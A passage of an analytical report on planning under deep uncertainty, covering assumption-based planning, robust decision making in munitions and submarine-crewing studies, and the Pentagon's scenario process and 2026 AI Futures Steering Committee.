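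Finally, the planners have to decide whether to study the failures separately or together. Three assumptions can fail in seven combinations (2³ − 1), and 23 can fail in more than eight million. Dewar and colleagues advise examining one failure at a time unless a combination clearly needs special attention. One combination does for this ministry, because AI that can run long projects unaided might widen one state's lead and give its rival a stronger reason to attack. By then the ministry would also depend more on AI agents, and so on the data centre that runs them. The second site should be large enough to run the agents as well as the essential services.

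### The method's limits, and Dewar's replies

Assumption-based planning can only start from an existing plan. Dewar accepts this, calling it a "post-planning" tool, and his closing chapter, *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, describes its place as a "relatively narrow niche". He finds it useful to keep the role limited, but adds that paying attention to assumptions can also help while people are still writing a plan. Organisations revise their plans repeatedly, so they nearly always have a draft to examine. However, a ministry could still spend years protecting a poor plan, because the method does not require it to compare that plan with a different one. RAND researchers later used assumption-based planning as a foundation for quantitative methods of making decisions under deep uncertainty, according to RAND's *Comparing Alternative U.S. Counterterrorism Strategies*.

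The method can also find only those assumptions that someone can imagine failing. Dewar aims to reduce avoidable surprises, not to prevent all of them, and is most concerned with those that come from assumptions the planners chose to make. He recommends showing outsiders a list headed "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of" so that they will add anything obvious that is missing. Repeating the exercise should also lengthen the list over time. These steps help, but planners may still dismiss a failure that someone has imagined. Dewar opens the book with a group of American officers in 1940 who dismiss out of hand one officer's suggestion that Japan might attack a naval base in Hawaii from the air.

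Another difficulty is that the method does not rank assumptions by probability. An assumption counts as vulnerable if any plausible event within the planning horizon could make it fail, whether the chance of that event is 1 per cent or 60. Dewar and colleagues let planners shorten an unmanageable list by multiplying importance by probability, but they advise against doing so early and want the organisation's leaders involved. They cite the Soviet withdrawal from Europe, which planners would have struck off such a list as too unlikely.

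That is a good reason to keep unlikely failures on the list, but it does not help the invented ministry choose if it can afford only two of its three hedges. If the second site costs 200 million and would prevent a loss of 10 billion in an attack, it pays for itself on average when the chance of an attack during the plan is above 2 per cent (200 million ÷ 10 billion). Officials who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above 2 per cent.

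There is little direct evidence that the method leads to better plans. Dewar and colleagues write that nothing could prove this in the short term, and that even following a plan over time could not prove it without a competing plan for comparison. They judge the method by whether planners find it useful. Dewar does report one change in the Army's plans. After RAND identified the implicit assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons, the Army revised its proposed doctrine to address the importance of keeping that lead.

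Force XXI is a less encouraging case. Dewar and colleagues carried out only the first two steps and left signposts and actions to Army planners. They found that operations other than war, such as peacekeeping, were the concept's most significant vulnerability. The Army's document also predicted long guerrilla campaigns, but the researchers found no action in it that fully addressed them. Army forces entered Iraq in 2003, eight years after the Army asked for the study, unready for counter-insurgency.

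## A munitions study and robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for comparing plans by running each one through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures. Unlike assumption-based planning, which tests plans through discussion, it normally uses a quantitative model, so analysts can estimate how far conditions would have to change before a plan fails. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applies the method to the mix of bombs and missiles the Pentagon should stockpile for its aircraft, which cost it billions of dollars.

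### Buying weapons for unknown wars

An air force has to buy its weapons before it knows which targets they will have to hit or how well an enemy will defend them. A crew usually has to fly close to the target to drop a cheap bomb, and air defences may shoot the aircraft down. A long-range missile lets the crew stay out of reach but costs far more. *Beyond Precision* (2023), from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington research institute, puts the price of a JDAM, an ordinary bomb with a guidance kit, at about $34,000. A JASSM, a long-range cruise missile, cost about $1,248,000, or about as much as 37 of those bombs. An air force that buys mostly missiles may run out of weapons in a long war against a weak enemy, while one that buys mostly bombs may lose many aircraft in a short war against a strong one.

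American planners have tended to estimate munitions requirements by picking a few wars and working out what each would need. In *Estimating Conventional Munitions Requirements*, Kassing, Crawford and colleagues (1991) urged planners to deal with uncertainties that they largely ignored. Loeb (2005), in a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, found that planners still predicted demand for guided weapons from a few specific scenarios and did not make cost an integral part of the calculation.

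According to Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression*, experts' initial estimates of how long recent wars would last and how many people they would kill or wound were often wrong by 100 per cent or more. If a war lasts twice as long as expected and uses weapons at a steady rate, a stock sized for the estimate runs out halfway through.

### From framing the choice to revising the plan

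Analysts begin by framing the choice with the officials who have to make it. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, sorts what matters into four groups: the actions planners can take, the uncertainties outside their control, the relationships that connect actions to results, and the measures they will use to judge those results. In a munitions study, the actions include how many of each weapon to stock, and the uncertainties include which wars will break out. The sorting depends on who is deciding, since the budget is an uncertainty for an air force planner but a choice for Congress.

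The analysts then run every plan through every future. Lempert and colleagues used a simple model that assigned weapons to targets, and placed it inside a scenario generator, a program that produced many thousands of plausible twenty-year series of military campaigns. The model had to be fast because testing ten plans against 5,000 futures, for example, takes 50,000 runs.

Next, the analysts search the results for the conditions in which each plan fails, and compare the trade-offs between plans. They use what they learn to design better plans, which they test against the same futures. Lempert's team started with a broad range of munitions mixes and then moved on to mixes that looked more robust. It examined how one of these, called Big+Deter-Mixed, performed in a "Moderate" and an "Extreme" scenario.

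The team found a strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. Its success depended on both the mix of weapons in store and the rules for replacing them after each campaign. In an invented example, an air force has 1,000 missiles, fires 600 in one campaign and faces another three years later. If it replaces 200 a year, it enters the second campaign with 1,000. A second air force that started with 1,200, fired the same number and replaced only 100 a year would have 900. The opening stock determines what an air force can do in its first campaign, but over twenty years the replacement rule may matter more.

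The munitions study was a proof of concept, so it is better evidence that the method can handle such a question than that the Pentagon should buy a particular mix. A civilian case shows more clearly how much a rule for revising the plan can add. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. The agency had not considered climate change when it adopted a 25-year plan in 2005 to use 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures, and it failed in 120. The agency defined failure as a total cost, including the cost of shortages, at least 20 per cent above its best estimate.

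Most of the failures occurred only when three of the six uncertain factors combined: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, the share of it that reached underground reserves dropped by at least 3 per cent, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then kept the plan's early investments but added a rule that every five years the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand, and take corrective action if the gap had passed a preset threshold. That rule alone cut the number of failures from 120 to about 30. The agency adopted it with some extra early spending on recycling and on storing water for dry years, which brought the number down to 25. Making every improvement on the list at once could have removed nearly all the remaining failures, but would have been harder to carry out.

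### Finding the failure region in Australia's submarine plans

With only six uncertain factors, a careful analyst might have found the dangerous combination by eye, but defence problems often have many more. Researchers at the University of New South Wales in Canberra have applied such methods to several of these problems. In *Multi-Objective Decision Making in Multi-Period Acquisition Planning Under Deep Uncertainty*, Moallemi, Elsawah and colleagues (2018) studied how many expensive assets to buy at the outset and when to replace or upgrade them. In *Exploratory modelling and analysis to support decision-making under deep uncertainty*, Kahagalage, Turan and colleagues (2024) examined a plan for the Royal Australian Navy that a computer had optimised for fixed conditions, and found that relying on best estimates could mislead planners.

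*Multi-Objective Robust Decision-Making Approach to a Joint Problem Under Deep Uncertainty* (Turan, Kahagalage and Elsawah, 2026) models a case based on Australia's move from six diesel submarines to eight nuclear-powered ones by the mid-2050s, and examines whether the navy would have the crews. The simulation runs from 2020 to 2062 in three-month steps. Officers and sailors join at the lowest of four ranks and rise one rank at a time, so the navy cannot hire experienced people to fill a gap. A plan sets how many people to recruit and how quickly to move them between duties and ranks. Turan and colleagues judged each plan by the average number of submarines available and the cost of surplus staff.

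Turan and colleagues treated 24 factors as deeply uncertain: the delivery date of each new submarine, and 16 rates at which people of different ranks leave the navy. A computer search using the best estimate of every factor produced 28 plans, each with a different balance between availability and cost. They ran every plan through the same 20,000 futures, 560,000 runs in all, and counted a run as a failure if the navy had fewer than five submarines available on average.

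To find what the failures had in common, they used scenario discovery, a statistical search for a simple set of conditions under which plans tend to fail. Each uncertain factor is treated as a dimension and each future as a point, and the search looks for a box that contains many failures and few successes. One common procedure starts with a box around all the points and repeatedly trims a thin slice from whichever side has the smallest share of failures, until the box is small. Each side that has moved gives planners a readable condition, such as "more than 2 per cent of these officers leave each quarter".

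Two numbers measure how good the box is. Coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside it, and density is the share of the runs inside it that are failures. Suppose 200 of 1,000 runs fail, and a box contains 190 runs, 124 of them failures. Its coverage is 62 per cent (124 ÷ 200) and its density is 65 per cent (124 ÷ 190). Shrinking the box usually raises density but lowers coverage, so analysts have to compromise. They also prefer a box with few conditions, because people have to understand it.

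Turan and colleagues chose a box with almost exactly these values, a coverage of 0.62 and a density of 0.65. It had three conditions, all about how many officers leave in a quarter:

| Officers | Best estimate | Failure region begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest rank, in the "reset" phase after crew duty | 1.25% | 1.3% |
| Lowest rank, preparing to return to a crew | 1.25% | 1.1% |
| Second rank, in the "reset" phase | 1.5% | 2.1% |

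The best estimate for one group is therefore already inside the dangerous range, and for another it is just outside. Only the estimate for second-rank officers leaves the navy much of a margin. Their departure rate would make a good signpost. Planners could set a trigger at, say, 1.8 per cent, and the navy would decide whether to raise these officers' pay if the rate reached it. But the box is an imperfect warning, because more than a third of the failures lie outside it and the navy still had enough submarines in about a third of the runs inside it.

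Turan and colleagues also repeated the search, judging every candidate plan in 25 varied futures instead of only the best-estimate one. This took about nine times as much computing and produced 29 plans. They called a plan robust if it kept at least five submarines available in at least 80 per cent of the 20,000 futures. Only six of the original 28 plans met this standard, but all 29 new ones did, and none of the new ones failed in any future. In this model at least, planners gained far more from considering 25 futures while designing plans than from testing finished plans against 20,000.

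### Comparing plans by regret

Counting failures requires a line between success and failure, such as five submarines. Analysts can also compare plans by regret, which they calculate separately for each future:

R(plan, future) = best result in that future − the plan's result

A fictional defence ministry has three ways to equip its forces, and officials have scored each from 0 to 100 under slow, steady and fast AI progress. The conventional force relies on crewed ships and aircraft. The AI-heavy force relies on autonomous systems. Under the staged purchase, the ministry buys some of both now and decides on the rest in three years. Regrets are in brackets.

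| | Slow progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional force | 90 (0) | 60 (10) | 20 (70) | 70 |
| AI-heavy force | 40 (50) | 70 (0) | 90 (0) | 50 |
| Staged purchase | 75 (15) | 68 (2) | 70 (20) | 20 |

If AI progress is fast, for example, the AI-heavy force does best with 90, so a ministry that bought the conventional force would have a regret of 90 − 20 = 70. The staged purchase's largest regret is the smallest of the three, which makes it the most robust plan by this measure. But it is not the best plan in any of the futures, so an analyst who only looked for the best plan in each one would have dropped it. Popper describes a similar case with four plans, in which a hybrid was second best across most of the range of assumptions, and warns that a search for the optimal plan would probably have missed it.

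Low regret does not guarantee a good result. If every plan on the list scored below 20 in some future, the best of them would have zero regret there, and the ministry might still lose the war. Regret also depends on which plans are on the list. If a supplier offered a new force that scored 100 with fast progress, the regret of the other three plans in that future would rise by 10, although they would perform no worse.

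The officials have not yet said how likely each future is. They can now ask how likely slow progress would have to be for the conventional force to become the better choice. Suppose they agree to give steady progress a 10 per cent chance, and write p for the chance of slow progress. Fast progress then has a chance of 0.9 − p, and the expected scores are:

Conventional force: 90p + 60 × 0.1 + 20(0.9 − p) = 24 + 70p

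Staged purchase: 75p + 68 × 0.1 + 70(0.9 − p) = 69.8 + 5p

The conventional force beats the staged purchase only when 65p is more than 45.8, that is, when slow progress is more than about 70 per cent likely. The AI-heavy force beats the staged purchase only when slow progress is less than about 33 per cent likely. An official who puts it at 40 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 65 disagree widely about AI, but both should choose the staged purchase. According to Popper, robust decision making seeks this kind of agreement, on the decision rather than on the assumptions behind it. An official who is 80 per cent sure of slow progress has good reason to reject the staged purchase, but the others can at least see from the calculation which of that official's beliefs they would have to change.

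### Judgements inside the ranges and scores

Critics can object that the method only moves the guesswork from predicting the future to choosing how widely each factor may vary. That choice can determine the result. Turan and colleagues found that late deliveries had almost no effect on how many submarines were available. But they varied each delivery date by at most six months in either direction, so the finding does not apply to a three-year delay.

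Their ranges for departures had the opposite effect. They let the rate for second-rank officers in reset vary from 1.5 to 3 per cent a quarter, although their best estimate was 1.5. Nearly all of the 20,000 futures therefore had higher departure rates than the first 28 plans were designed for. Some of those plans might have passed if the range had extended equally far above and below the best estimate. The 80 per cent standard adds another judgement, because counting futures treats them all as equally likely. Much policy advice contains unstated probabilities of this kind.

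The scores raise the same difficulty. The staged purchase gets 70 for fast progress only because the officials assumed its second stage would arrive in time to matter. If long supplier queues pushed the true score below 40, the purchase's regret would exceed 50 and the AI-heavy force would be the more robust choice. The ministry should therefore check the lead time for the second order before debating the pace of AI progress further.

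Defenders of the method reply that ordinary analysis contains as many judgements and makes them harder to find. Lempert and colleagues give an example from 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, which it later renewed. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts varied this compensation from nothing to the whole loss, along with 16 other factors. They found that whether the guarantee saved money depended mostly on two of the 17, the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay and the chance of an attack that cost more than $40 billion. If the official estimates had assumed almost any level of compensation above zero, they would have shown the guarantee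 saving taxpayers money.

The reply is partly persuasive. Turan and colleagues published their ranges, so a reader can see that six months is a small delay for a submarine and ask for another run. But this helps only if someone checks the ranges. A minister who hears only that 29 out of 29 plans were robust will learn no more about the assumptions than one who receives a single forecast.

### When one bad future decides everything

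Choosing the plan whose largest regret is smallest gives whoever adds the most extreme future great influence over the result. Suppose an official adds a fourth column to the ministry's table, in which an enemy finds a way to disable AI systems, and scores the conventional force at 90, the staged purchase at 15 and the AI-heavy force at 5. The largest regrets become 70 for the conventional force, 75 for the staged purchase and 85 for the AI-heavy force. The new column makes the conventional force the most robust choice, even though nobody has discussed how likely that future is.

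Analysts can also use measures other than the largest regret. Turan and colleagues judged availability by the tenth percentile, the level that a plan exceeds in nine futures out of ten, so that a few extreme results could not determine their conclusion. Analysts can also calculate how likely the extreme future would have to be to change the choice of plan. If the ministry's other three futures are equally likely, the conventional force has a higher expected score than the staged purchase only when the chance of the enemy's breakthrough is above about 16 per cent. Officials who think the breakthrough is far less likely than that can keep the staged purchase and pay for a hedging action, such as training crews to operate without AI.

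Percentiles can also mislead, because a plan that led to nuclear war in 5 per cent of futures could pass a test based on the tenth percentile. The right measure depends on whether planners could recover from the worst result. A navy that is one submarine short for some years can recover by recruiting more officers, so the tenth percentile is adequate. For decisions that could start a nuclear war, it makes sense to give the most weight to the worst cases, provided officials have argued about which of them are plausible.

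### Planning without a trusted model

The Australian study uses a simulation that few people would dispute, because navies have recorded for decades how officers join, gain experience and leave. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop or how a crisis between AI powers would unfold. The same difficulty arose when RAND looked for better ways to plan the US Air Force's investments. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) recommended robust decision making, but workshop participants doubted that suitable models existed or would be realistic enough, and wondered whether the Air Force had the staff. Other organisations also lack skills and tools. *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty* (Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues) reports that few organisations use such methods in practice, partly because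 the resources for them are scattered.

Leftwich and colleagues advised the Air Force to begin with a mostly qualitative test on one real investment decision. The test would not need sophisticated models of AI, quantum computing and other new technologies, and such models might not exist. They thought it would take eight to twelve months, which is a long time given how quickly AI changes.

Popper goes further and argues that officials already use models when they disagree about foreign policy, but keep them in their heads. Analysts can ask each official to write down what would cause what, compare the answers, and test a plan against all of them. These models would be rough, but the officials already rely on them. In the invented ministry, one official might write that the supply of computing power limits AI progress, and another that the supply of good ideas does. The analysts can fill in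 the table once under each view. If the staged purchase has the lowest maximum regret both times, the ministry can go ahead with it without settling the dispute. If the answer changes, the disagreement is worth paying researchers to investigate.

This answers the objection only in part, because more runs cannot correct a mistake they all share. Turan and colleagues held the size of each submarine's crew fixed, so none of their 20,000 futures includes a submarine that needs fewer people. *Driving in the Dark* (2011), a set of ten propositions about prediction and national security, calls planning across a range of scenarios good practice but warns that it will not prevent predictive failure. It recommends delaying some decisions and making production more agile, which would help even in futures that no one had simulated. Consistent with this, Lempert's munitions team found that the replacement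 rules mattered as well as the stock.

Escalation is even harder to model, because adversaries react to the plan. A rival that sees the ministry order an AI-heavy force may attack early, so the scores in each column of the table would depend on what the rival believed about the purchase.

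## The Pentagon's planning scenarios and its AI Futures Steering Committee

Testing plans against scenarios works only if someone writes the scenarios, keeps them up to date and gets planners to use them. The Pentagon has tried to organise this work since 2002, with mixed results. In December 2025 Congress gave it a related task, ordering it to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to prepare the armed forces for AGI.

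### A common starting point

During the 1990s each American armed service worked out its needs from its own assumptions, and the answers tended to favour the forces it already preferred. When Donald Rumsfeld became defence secretary in 2001, he had no objective way to decide whether the Navy should have more ships or the Air Force more fighters, because discussions stalled over whose assumptions were right. *Defense Strategy* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor of federal agencies, traces the Pentagon's scenario process to his frustration. The Pentagon called the process the Analytic Agenda and later Support for Strategic Analysis.

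Three offices shared the work, and for each threat they were supposed to write three products of increasing detail. The policy office wrote the planning scenario, which described the threat, the adversary's capabilities, American objectives and the assumptions everyone should use. The Joint Staff, which works for the country's most senior military officer, wrote the concept of operations, which described how American forces would fight and with which major units. The Pentagon's cost and programme analysts, an office known as CAPE, then wrote the Detailed View, an estimate of the number and type of all the units needed to support that concept.

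For an invasion of an ally, for example, the planning scenario might specify the warning time, and the concept of operations might list the brigades and fighter squadrons to send first. The Detailed View would add the fuel, transport and medical units needed to support them.

Each service then ran its own studies from this common starting point. The forces in the products were examples, and the services were supposed to try others. The results mattered for a long time. The Navy, for instance, tested each part of its fleet against the scenario that strained it most, and used the findings to help set the goals of its 30-year shipbuilding plan.

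### Late products and untested assumptions

The Detailed View was the first product to fail, and CAPE stopped making it in 2012. According to GAO, each one took one to two years, partly because the offices wanted everyone involved to agree and partly because the services wanted enough detail to run their own models of a whole campaign. Analysts found the finished product hard to vary. The services still wanted the detail after 2012, so some of it moved into the concepts of operations, which also became slow to write. The Joint Staff stopped writing those in 2015 and withdrew all the existing ones in March 2018 because they were outdated or did not fit the new National Defense Strategy.

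The planning scenarios were late too. The policy office updated none of them from May 2017 to January 2018, while it was working on that strategy, which shifted attention from terrorism to China and Russia. In August 2018 it sent out short updates to three scenarios for use in the 2020 budget, but all four services had already finished their analysis for that budget. Some had revised the old concepts of operations on their own, for example by adding newer intelligence about adversaries. This made each service's analysis more realistic but prevented the comparison between services that the process was meant to allow.

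The services had also left important assumptions untested. Most of the examples are classified, but a public one is that all four tended to assume their forces would be highly ready when a war began, even though they were reporting readiness problems at the time and expected to need four years or more to fix them. Analysts could have tested this assumption with existing methods, for example by rerunning a campaign with a quarter of the squadrons unfit to fly to see whether the plan still worked. The concepts of operations also relied on overwhelming force, which officials in the policy office considered unrealistic against an advanced adversary.

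Officials gave GAO several reasons why the services avoided bolder studies. The services feared that such studies would endanger their forces or limit their options. They had also used their part in drafting the products to get favoured ships and aircraft into the common starting point, so studies that stayed close to it tended to confirm the need for those ships and aircraft. Pay, existing contracts and legal obligations took up most of each year's budget, so service officials expected to change only a small part of it. The services also had few analysts to spare for more ambitious work.

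These reasons are hard for any one service to overcome alone. If the Navy showed that it could manage with fewer ships, the Air Force could use the finding to argue for taking the Navy's money, and the Navy would have no similar study to use in return. An instruction from above removes some of this risk. For the 2019 budget, the Air Force was ordered to compare different rates of buying the F-35, the aircraft in RAND's study of competing manufacturers, with spending on munitions and the defence of its bases. It reached the awkward conclusion that it could reduce risk by keeping purchases of its favourite aircraft steady instead of increasing them, and by spending the savings on munitions.

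The Pentagon accepted GAO's three recommendations but defended the idea behind the process, blaming its problems on poor implementation. It added that the services routinely varied their assumptions in internal studies. That may well be true, but a study that a service keeps to itself does not help a defence secretary choose between services. The process had little effect on large decisions in any case. In a 2016 memorandum, the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that wars and major budget cuts had caused the big shifts in spending since the Cold War.

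### New rules for analysis

GAO recommended that the Pentagon decide which products it needed and update them, require the services to explore alternatives and test named assumptions, and find a way to compare forces across services. In April 2021 the deputy secretary set up an Analysis Working Group to guide this work, and in February 2022 issued the group's standards. Under these standards, at least one case in a joint campaign study should use the common starting point, but analysts are expected to add others that depart from it. They must offer several options instead of a single recommendation and highlight their key assumptions. Because nobody can be sure how well a new technology will work, they must also calculate how the results change if it performs better or worse than planned.

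GAO now lists all three recommendations as implemented. The Pentagon has also updated its main planning scenarios to match the 2018 strategy and published new concepts and data to go with them. But GAO based the status largely on the two memoranda. The 2022 memorandum does not explicitly require anyone to keep the products current, which GAO warns will take sustained attention. The old process also had good written guidance, yet the services avoided testing some assumptions. Their own studies would show whether they test those assumptions now, but much of that work is secret.

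### Section 1535

In July 2025, the Senate bill *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025) proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" for the Pentagon. Congress put an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" into Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

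The defence secretary had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs are its co-chairs. The other named members are the second-in-command of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau; the under secretaries for acquisition, research and intelligence; the comptroller, who runs the budget; and the chief digital and AI officer. The secretary can add others. The committee has six duties:

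- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or reach AGI, and for reducing the risks.
- Analyse forecasts, over several time horizons, of the models, AI agents, chips and other technologies that could lead to AGI.
- Assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
- Analyse how putting advanced AI into military networks would affect operations and commanders.
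- Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, including safeguards for human decision-making, the resources required and measurable goals.
- Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop ways to defend against it.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The statutory section expires on 31 December 2027.

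The second duty concerns forecasts, but the section doesn't require the committee to consider more than one way that AI could develop. The committee could comply by planning only for the path to AGI it considers most likely, which is the approach the Army's planners took for Army 21. Senator Jim Banks suggested something broader in a March 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). He wrote that nobody knows whether progress will be rapid or slow, and that the Pentagon should prepare for a variety of possibilities.

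Section 1535 also does not define AGI, so two committee members could accept the same forecast of what AI will be able to do in 2029 and still disagree about whether that would be AGI.

### No public sign of a meeting

*The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reported that as of 30 June no public material showed whether the Pentagon had set up the AI Futures Steering Committee by the deadline or whether the committee had met. In early December, there still appeared to be no announcement, meeting record or published finding.

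Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer and a member of the committee by law, testified to a House subcommittee six weeks after the deadline. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), he described the Pentagon's AI strategy and its main projects at length but mentioned neither the committee nor AGI. Banks had asked for a staff briefing on the committee by early May. Any briefing would probably have been private.

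The silence is only weak evidence that the committee has not met, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation or meetings. Other officials have been more open about similar work. A separate government task force on AI first met on 15 October 2026. Its leader, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described the risk study and committees it had set up on television the next day, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026).

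The committee has little time left. Basumallik and colleagues calculated that it might meet only three or four times before its report was due, depending on when it started. If it first met in October, a quarterly schedule would allow two meetings, in which thirteen senior officials would have to cover all six duties.

### Higher rank and a shorter interval

On paper, the committee corrects several weaknesses of the scenario process. Three offices ran that process, and two of them stopped taking part. Section 1535 puts the Pentagon's second-ranking civilian and the country's second-ranking military officer in charge of the committee. It also brings the services and the comptroller together. In 2019, GAO had found that the Pentagon had no body to weigh one service's forces against another's.

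The involvement of senior officials has not been enough before. The holders of the same two posts signed the 2016 memorandum, in which they described cracks in the department's analytic foundation and told the policy office to identify key assumptions for the services to test. Two years later, GAO found that the guidance still only encouraged such tests and that the services generally did not do them. Basumallik and colleagues also warn that the committee's members may delegate the work to subordinates with less authority, who could draft a report that satisfies Congress and leave the harder disagreements for later.

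The review interval is a clearer improvement. The Pentagon must write a new National Defense Strategy at least every four years and, in the years between, assess whether the current one needs revision. GAO reports that in 2024 the Pentagon adopted guidance that provides for an annual check on whether its 2023 AI strategy needs updating. A three-month interval suits AI better because developers release new leading models many times a year.

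Frequent meetings are useful only if the committee has new analysis to discuss. A Detailed View begun at its first meeting might be ready just as the committee expired. Even the mostly qualitative trial that RAND researchers proposed for the Air Force's investments would have taken eight to twelve months. The committee therefore needs quicker work, such as a workshop on one assumption or a comparison of the latest test results with the previous quarter's.

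The law's list of committee members omits the under secretary for policy, whose office writes the planning scenarios, and the director of CAPE, which reviews the services' budgets. The secretary can add both. Otherwise, the committee could reach a firm view about AGI that never enters the scenarios the Army and Navy use to calculate how many soldiers and ships they need. Six of the thirteen named members represent services or the National Guard, which have existing programmes to protect.

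The dates also create a problem that arose in 2018. The president's budget for 2028 is legally due on 1 February 2027, the day after the committee's report, though presidents often send it late. The services will have finished their proposals long before then. The deputy secretary and the comptroller can act on the findings earlier because they will hear them in meetings. But the first budget that members of Congress and outside experts can use the report to influence is the one for 2029, which the services will prepare during 2027.

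### No triggers and no duty to revise

If the committee learned at one meeting that a Chinese laboratory had AI that could do most of its own research, the law would require the members to meet again within three months. The law sets no triggers and does not tell the committee to set any, although RAND researchers have recommended them for AGI planning. The nearest equivalent is the "measurable goals" in the fifth duty, but these measure what the Pentagon has done. For example, an official could report that the department had met its target of training 10,000 people to use AI agents while the assumption behind the training was proving wrong.

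Banks came closer to the idea of a signpost. He proposed that the committee ask which indicators, such as power, cooling, chip movements and building layout, would reveal a secret Chinese data centre, and how China might hide them. The second question would help check whether a signpost is hard to fake. However, his letter has no legal force and does not tie any decision to these indicators.

The Pentagon already has assumptions that need this treatment. In a January 2026 memorandum on AI strategy, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how reliably AI systems do what people intend. The assumption is load-bearing, because if it is wrong the Pentagon should test systems for longer before using them. Planners could watch for serious failures of AI systems in service, compare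 the damage with the harm from delay, and agree beforehand what result would make them slow down. Section 1535 allows the committee to do this but does not require it.

Another assumption, that an enemy would leave commercial data centres alone, failed during 2026. Stanley told Congress that Iran had retaliated with drones and missiles against such centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in Operation Epic Fury, an American campaign in the Middle East. However, an attack made in retaliation does not show that a rival would strike to stop an AI lead. Stanley described a plan for computing at three scales: national centres of more than 100 megawatts, regional centres of more than 10, and portable units of up to one. The portable units would be a useful hedge because crews could move or replace them quickly, but the national centres would still be large fixed targets. If officials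 had set a trigger for this kind of attack, they would have decided beforehand whether it should change where the largest centres go.

The law also does not require anyone to revise a plan in response to the committee's findings, or to explain why they left it unchanged. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 was stricter. According to Basumallik and colleagues, it gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and ordered him to review the directive every year because AI capabilities were changing so fast. Section 1535 also names a person and a date for the report, but it does not name a document that the report should change. Even under the Ten Year Rule, any British department could ask for an early review. The American committee's co-chairs can call extra meetings, but the law gives the other members no right to demand one.

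Congress had a fair reason not to write triggers into the law. Standards set by legislation may quickly become outdated and then be hard to change, as Basumallik and colleagues point out about a neighbouring section on testing AI models. A test score chosen in December 2025 might have been surpassed before the committee's first meeting. Congress could have avoided this by requiring the committee to choose its own triggers, publish those that were not secret, and replace them as AI improved. The committee can still do all of this voluntarily, but the record of the scenario process gives little reason to expect it, since the services generally tested their assumptions only when ordered to.

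Some members of Congress have sought a stronger arrangement. In June 2026 Harrigan (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed giving the chief digital and AI officer much of this work permanently. The office would define several tiers of AGI, run exercises on crises that advanced AI might cause, and write response plans. It would also set benchmarks for its own performance and explain any misses to Congress. The exercises and response plans would come closer to scenario planning than anything in Section 1535, though the benchmarks would again measure the office's work rather than the state of the world. A subcommittee draft of the 2027 act from May, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents, which could supply useful signposts. The draft's summary lists no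 change to the steering committee.

### Who supplies the evidence

Section 1535 does not require the committee to consult anyone outside the Pentagon or to commission independent tests. The committee's members will judge technology that their own departments are buying and have promised to adopt quickly. Congress took more care with the 2018 National Defense Strategy, creating a separate commission to review its assumptions and risks.

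The Pentagon's tests of AI models will come too late to help the committee. Under the neighbouring Section 1533, a team led by the chief digital and AI officer has until 1 June 2027 to finish a standard framework for assessing AI models, four months after the committee's report is due. The Pentagon must then assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028, the day after the committee expires. Basumallik and colleagues add that "major" excludes any system with fewer than 500 users a year, although some of the most powerful systems may be available to only a few people.

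After an order from the defence secretary in May 2025, the office that oversees realistic testing of new weapons also made large cuts to its civilian staff, including those who assessed individual weapons programmes. GAO warns that if the shortage continues, the office will struggle to oversee the tests that show whether weapons work.

The committee has no staff or budget of its own and will have to borrow both, most naturally from the chief digital and AI officer. The Pentagon renamed that officer's organisation the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 without changing its mission, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The office's AI risk staff are already stretched. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported on the division responsible for making military AI safe and trustworthy. According to Oliverio's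 summary of the findings in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division had three of its ten authorised posts filled in February, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April.

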